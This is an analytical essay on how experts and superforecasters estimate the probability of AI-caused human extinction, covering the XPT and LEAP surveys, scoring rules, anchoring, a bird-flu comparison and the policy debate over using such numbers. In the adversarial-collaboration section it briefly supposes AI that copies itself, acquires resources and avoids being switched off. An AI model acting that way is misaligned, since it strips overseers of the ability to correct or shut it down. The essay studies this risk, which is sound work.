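A median can hide disagreement within a group. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out how widely the XPT's AI experts differed on AI extinction by 2100. A quarter of them gave 0.25% or less, and another quarter gave 12% or more. Among the 88 superforecasters, a quarter gave at least 1%, while another quarter gave numbers too small to see on an ordinary chart.

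The superforecasters' highest estimate was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero estimate. More than a tenth of them gave less than 1 in 5 million, and some gave exactly zero. Those who gave zero may have considered extinction impossible, or they may have rounded down a small probability. The difference is large under a logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens.

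The AI experts' estimates for 2030 spread over about ten orders of magnitude. Their estimates for 2100 were closer together, apart from two that were far lower. People who agree that something almost certainly won't happen in the next few years can express that as 0.1% or as one in a billion, and the experts apparently did both. The graduates who changed from 2% to 1 in 30 million may also have had trouble putting a number on such a belief.

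The superforecasters' median is nevertheless fairly stable. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one reader noted that for extinction from any cause, the upper end of the median's 95% confidence interval was only about twice the lower end. Another suggested that rounding could be part of the reason. If many forecasters choose the same round number near the middle, adding or removing a few people hardly changes the median. The interval may therefore be narrow partly because many forecasters favor 1% as a round number, and not only because they hold similar beliefs.

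Anchoring may have affected the specialists too. The organisers gave them background material that included earlier expert estimates where these existed. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at 1 in 10. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that some experts based their forecasts on Ord's figures, and that a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence.

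The two groups' medians differ by a factor of eight, so the groups can't both have simply copied the same published estimate. Earlier estimates could still have raised both medians, but we can't tell by how much, because the tournament had no comparison group that forecast without seeing those estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the problem to grow, because future forecasters who are paid for predicting each other's answers can start from the XPT's published medians.

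### The missing test of the one-in-X format

In September 2024, Karger said that the Forecasting Research Institute had not yet used the list of rare events when asking experts or superforecasters for their estimates, but might in future. The institute's 2025 article on the tournament's accuracy still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts among its upcoming work. Nobody seems to have published a test on specialists since.

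The institute's employee who thought that superforecasters' fluency with probabilities would protect them also expected the experts to change less than the public, because most experts had settled views before the tournament. A critic in the same discussion accepted both points but replied that the changes could still be large. If superforecasters' answers fell by a factor of 1,000 and experts' by a factor of 10,000, the superforecasters' 0.38% would become about 1 in 263,000, and the AI experts' 3% would become about 1 in 333,000. Both groups would have changed far less than the graduates, but the experts' estimate would now be slightly lower than the superforecasters' instead of well above it.

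The superforecasters' existing answers suggest a smaller change. They typed one in a million for 2030, and in many cases well below that for 2100, without a list of small probabilities to prompt them. The AI experts also gave tiny numbers for 2030, so they knew how to write them and probably chose 3% for 2100 over smaller numbers. This is less clear for the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed, because they answered quickly as part of a long questionnaire.

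An inexpensive survey could test this by trying both formats, with and without examples, on specialists who haven't given a public estimate before. Someone who has already told colleagues that her estimate is 10% may repeat it in any format.

### A question that specialists misread

The Forecasting Research Institute itself mixed up two quantities in *Introducing LEAP*, the first report from its LEAP expert panel. The report originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, meaning AI that could, among other things, outdo any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer. Readers checked the questionnaire and found that panelists had instead predicted what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid", rather than "slow" or "moderate", as the best description of progress when asked at the end of 2030.

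The share of votes a panelist expects "rapid" progress to receive can differ from the probability she gives it. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance of rapid progress, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. She should then expect "rapid" to receive 17% of the votes (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10%). Reading that 17% as a probability would make her seem almost twice as confident in rapid progress as she is. If every panelist had expected the same 80% and 10%, the reported 23% would correspond to a probability of about 19%.

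The institute corrected the report and the article in November 2025. Both now say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario, but the correction can't show how the panelists understood the question. At least one superforecaster said he had taken it to be about a probability, and others probably did the same, since the descriptions of the three scenarios ran to several pages. The institute had a good reason for the unusual wording, because it can count votes in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". But the forecasts are of limited use if respondents misunderstood what they were forecasting.

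This error affected one of the 18 questions, which was about the pace of AI rather than extinction. It is still a warning about surveys of specialists, because even the survey's designers misread a percentage.

### What forecasters got wrong about AI

Superforecasters earned their reputation in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, where Philip Tetlock's team answered more than 400 questions over four years. Its average Brier scores were 25% to 70% better than those of an official control group, rival research teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to secret information. But most of the questions covered two years or less, and few concerned events as unlikely as one in a thousand.

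The XPT's first results on AI were much less impressive. The table shows the probability each group gave to the level of performance AI actually reached, according to the institute.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
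| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so a forecaster who was wrong about that would be wrong four times. It is therefore fairer to treat the errors in the table as one large mistake than as four. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' numbers would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' numbers a chance of about 1 in 500.

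Superforecasters underestimated the chance of something unfamiliar. In the usual account of small probabilities, people exaggerate such chances. On climate technology, superforecasters expected too much change, but less than the experts did. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters also expected less change than the experts on AI, but there the experts were closer to the truth.

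Neither group forecast especially well. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't occur, which such rules predict well. The no-change rule would also give human extinction a probability of zero, and that forecast would appear correct for as long as humans survived.

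Experts have continued to underestimate AI since the XPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says LEAP's median expert expected AI to score 33% on a difficult programming test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

Superforecasters no longer always expect less progress from AI than other groups do. In a later LEAP survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panelists forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The superforecasters' median was 2028, the experts' was 2030 and the public's was 2037.

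This makes the 0.38% estimate from 2022 a poor guide to what superforecasters would say now. When the XPT's superforecasters had to assume that very capable AI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the risk of extinction rose more than fourfold. Superforecasters who now expect such AI sooner might give a higher estimate than in 2022, unless they have also become more confident that people can control it.

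### Why ordinary accuracy says little about tiny risks

Even a perfect record on ordinary questions might not show who is better at forecasting rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters. Both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a number below 1%. He would give a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance, exaggerating its probability 10,000-fold.

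If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the two forecasters differ on only 1% of events. Their logarithmic scores differ by about 0.01 on average on those events, and so by about 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, on average over all events. Luck changes the scores by far more than that. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that you would need around a hundred million forecasts from each forecaster to be 95% sure that the better one had the better score. With the Brier score, you would need around a trillion.

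These numbers assume that the forecasters answer different questions and that few of the events are rare. If both forecasters answered the same questions, and every event had a true chance below 1%, a rough calculation suggests that only about a thousand questions would be needed with the logarithmic score. A tournament that size would be large but possible, and asking about risks with known rates, such as lightning deaths, would reduce the number of questions needed.

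A test like that could show whether superforecasters handle small numbers better than experts or the public, but not whether they understand AI. Another problem is that forecasts for 2100 extend well beyond the range of the superforecasters' record. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, examined forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. So expertise sometimes helps with forecasts over decades, but we don't know whether it does for AI.

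The people who agreed to take part may also differ from those who refused. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that three superforecasters declined to join the XPT because they thought the risks weren't real and would rather do crosswords or read. If many others declined for that reason, the superforecasters' median was higher than it would have been if they had all taken part. Karger also thought some of the most worried experts may have declined because they were too busy trying to reduce the risks, which would have lowered the experts' median.

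### Bird flu, a case with a known outcome

Experts can disagree widely about the probability of a disaster and later learn whether it happened. In late 2005, when many people feared a bird flu pandemic, Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Baruch Fischhoff and two colleagues asked experts for the probability that the H5N1 virus would start spreading efficiently between humans within three years. The median answer was about 15% among medical experts and about 60% among the other experts at the same meeting, many of whom worked in technology.

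By the end of 2008, the virus had infected several hundred people but had not begun to spread efficiently from person to person, so the medical experts were closer. (A different virus, H1N1, caused the 2009 pandemic.) On the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 2, their median forecast scores 0.045 and the other group's scores 0.72.

But one outcome is weak evidence. Nothing would have happened 40% of the time if the true chance had been 60%, and 85% of the time if it had been 15%. Three years in which nothing happened were therefore about twice as likely under the medical experts' view (85 / 40), which is a reason to trust them somewhat more but doesn't prove them right. The true chance may also have been 1%, in which case both groups' estimates were far too high.

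For AI extinction, survival to 2100 would be even weaker evidence about which group is right. Its probability is 99.62% if the superforecasters' median is right and 97% if the AI experts' median is, so it would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03. Someone who thought the two groups equally credible today would, after 78 years without extinction, think it 51% likely that the superforecasters were right.

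Bird flu also left governments with a choice like the one they face with AI. In 2005, they had to decide whether to stockpile drugs without knowing which group to believe.

### What lies behind a 250-fold disagreement

The institute brought together 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical, to test whether specialists' numbers are mostly noise. Karger said that the worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. Each person spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project, and the two groups ended up about as far apart as they began. If their numbers were mostly noise, you would expect the disagreement to fade with discussion or to have no clear subject.

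The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics and the worried group made similar forecasts on some questions. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%.

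The thousand-year question includes milder disasters than extinction, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable. Even so, the sceptics gave 0.1% to one question and 30% to the other, so they weren't just using small numbers out of habit. They seem to believe the danger is real but distant. They also said they would raise their 0.1% to 1% if independent testers found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

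These participants kept their estimates through months of argument and tied them to particular events, which is better evidence of real belief than anything in the public surveys. The XPT graduates, by contrast, changed their answers enormously for no good reason. However, stubborn people would behave in much the same way as these participants. The institute looked for a question about the near future whose answer would bring the groups together, but the best one it found would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

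### Catastrophe forecasts from 2026

LEAP's survey of May and June 2026 shows how much the experts' estimates depend on the pace of progress they assume. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe under two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

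| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are the experts' medians. The institute's article gives none for superforecasters or the public on this question. In the rapid scenario, the experts gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the typical expert attributed two thirds of that risk to AI.

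In 2022, the XPT's AI experts gave 12% for the same outcome without assuming rapid progress, and its superforecasters gave 2.13%. LEAP's experts therefore give a lower estimate than the XPT's experts did, even in the rapid-progress scenario that worries them most. If progress is slow, they give about the same estimate as the XPT's superforecasters. AI improved faster between the two surveys than either XPT group had forecast, which might have led LEAP's experts to give higher estimates instead.

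The most likely reason is that the two surveys used different experts. LEAP recruited prominent computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists. The XPT's experts were a smaller group with many ties to effective altruism. An "expert" estimate of the risk is the judgment of the people a researcher chose to invite.

### Whether governments should use these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from disagreements like these that governments should not base policy on any such estimate. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. One is to count past cases, as car insurers do, but there are no past cases of anything like AI extinction. Another is to calculate from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids, because physics links the size of an impact to its frequency and effects, but nobody has a comparable theory of how people will build and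 govern AI. The last is to trust the forecaster's judgment because of her record, but no record can show skill at judging such a remote and unusual event.

They also give reasons to suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. In some circles, giving a high number is a sign of commitment. Scoring rules may also raise estimates, because a forecaster who is unsure which of many probabilities is right does best by reporting their average. Suppose she thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. Her average is about 0.5%, some 5,000 times the lower value. That is her best single number for a bet, but it may give a false impression of what she thinks most plausible.

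Their argument is partly political. A government that wants to restrict what people may do, such as releasing an AI model for anyone to use, owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and a 3% estimate from a forecaster with a good record isn't one.

Karger replies, in effect, that governments use probabilities whether or not anyone writes them down. A politician who holds a hearing on AI extinction assumes the risk is large enough to be worth the time. Publishing numbers lets others see that assumption and dispute it, much as surveys of economists have let people track inflation expectations since the 1960s.

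A simple example shows how a decision can imply a probability. Suppose a safety measure would cost $100 billion and cut the chance of extinction by a tenth. If a government values each of eight billion lives at $1 million, the measure is worth its cost when:

0.1 × p × 8 billion × $1 million = $100 billion, which gives p = 0.0125%

A government that rejects the measure because the danger is too small is acting as if the chance is below 1 in 8,000, even if it refuses to state a number. That threshold is about 30 times lower than the superforecasters' median, though far above the graduates' 1 in 30 million.

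Still, the calculation needs an estimate of the measure's effect too, and nobody can justify "a tenth" any better than 0.38%. A government might also reject the measure because it violates people's rights or wouldn't work, and neither reason implies anything about the size of the risk.

Uncertainty also counts against confident claims that the risk is small. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that they call restrictions on AI development unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know this. They answer a related objection by putting the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a respectable political principle rather than a finding about AI. Someone who thinks companies should first show that their products are safe would put the burden on the developers.

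Another reader noted that an estimate of 0.38%, even if accurate, already includes whatever precautions the forecaster expects people to take. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and everyone trusted engineers to deflect it, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the mission because the risk was so low. Some superforecasters may give low numbers for AI because they expect governments and companies to respond to danger, and those numbers would be too low if governments used them as a reason not to respond.

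The two sides agree on policy more than their arguments suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and Karger recommends checking whether a decision would stay the same under another group's forecast. A requirement to report serious AI accidents would probably meet both criteria. The estimates matter most for measures with large downsides, such as a ban on openly released models or a halt to development, which might be justified if the risk is 3% but not if it is one in a million. Specialists disagree most in these cases.
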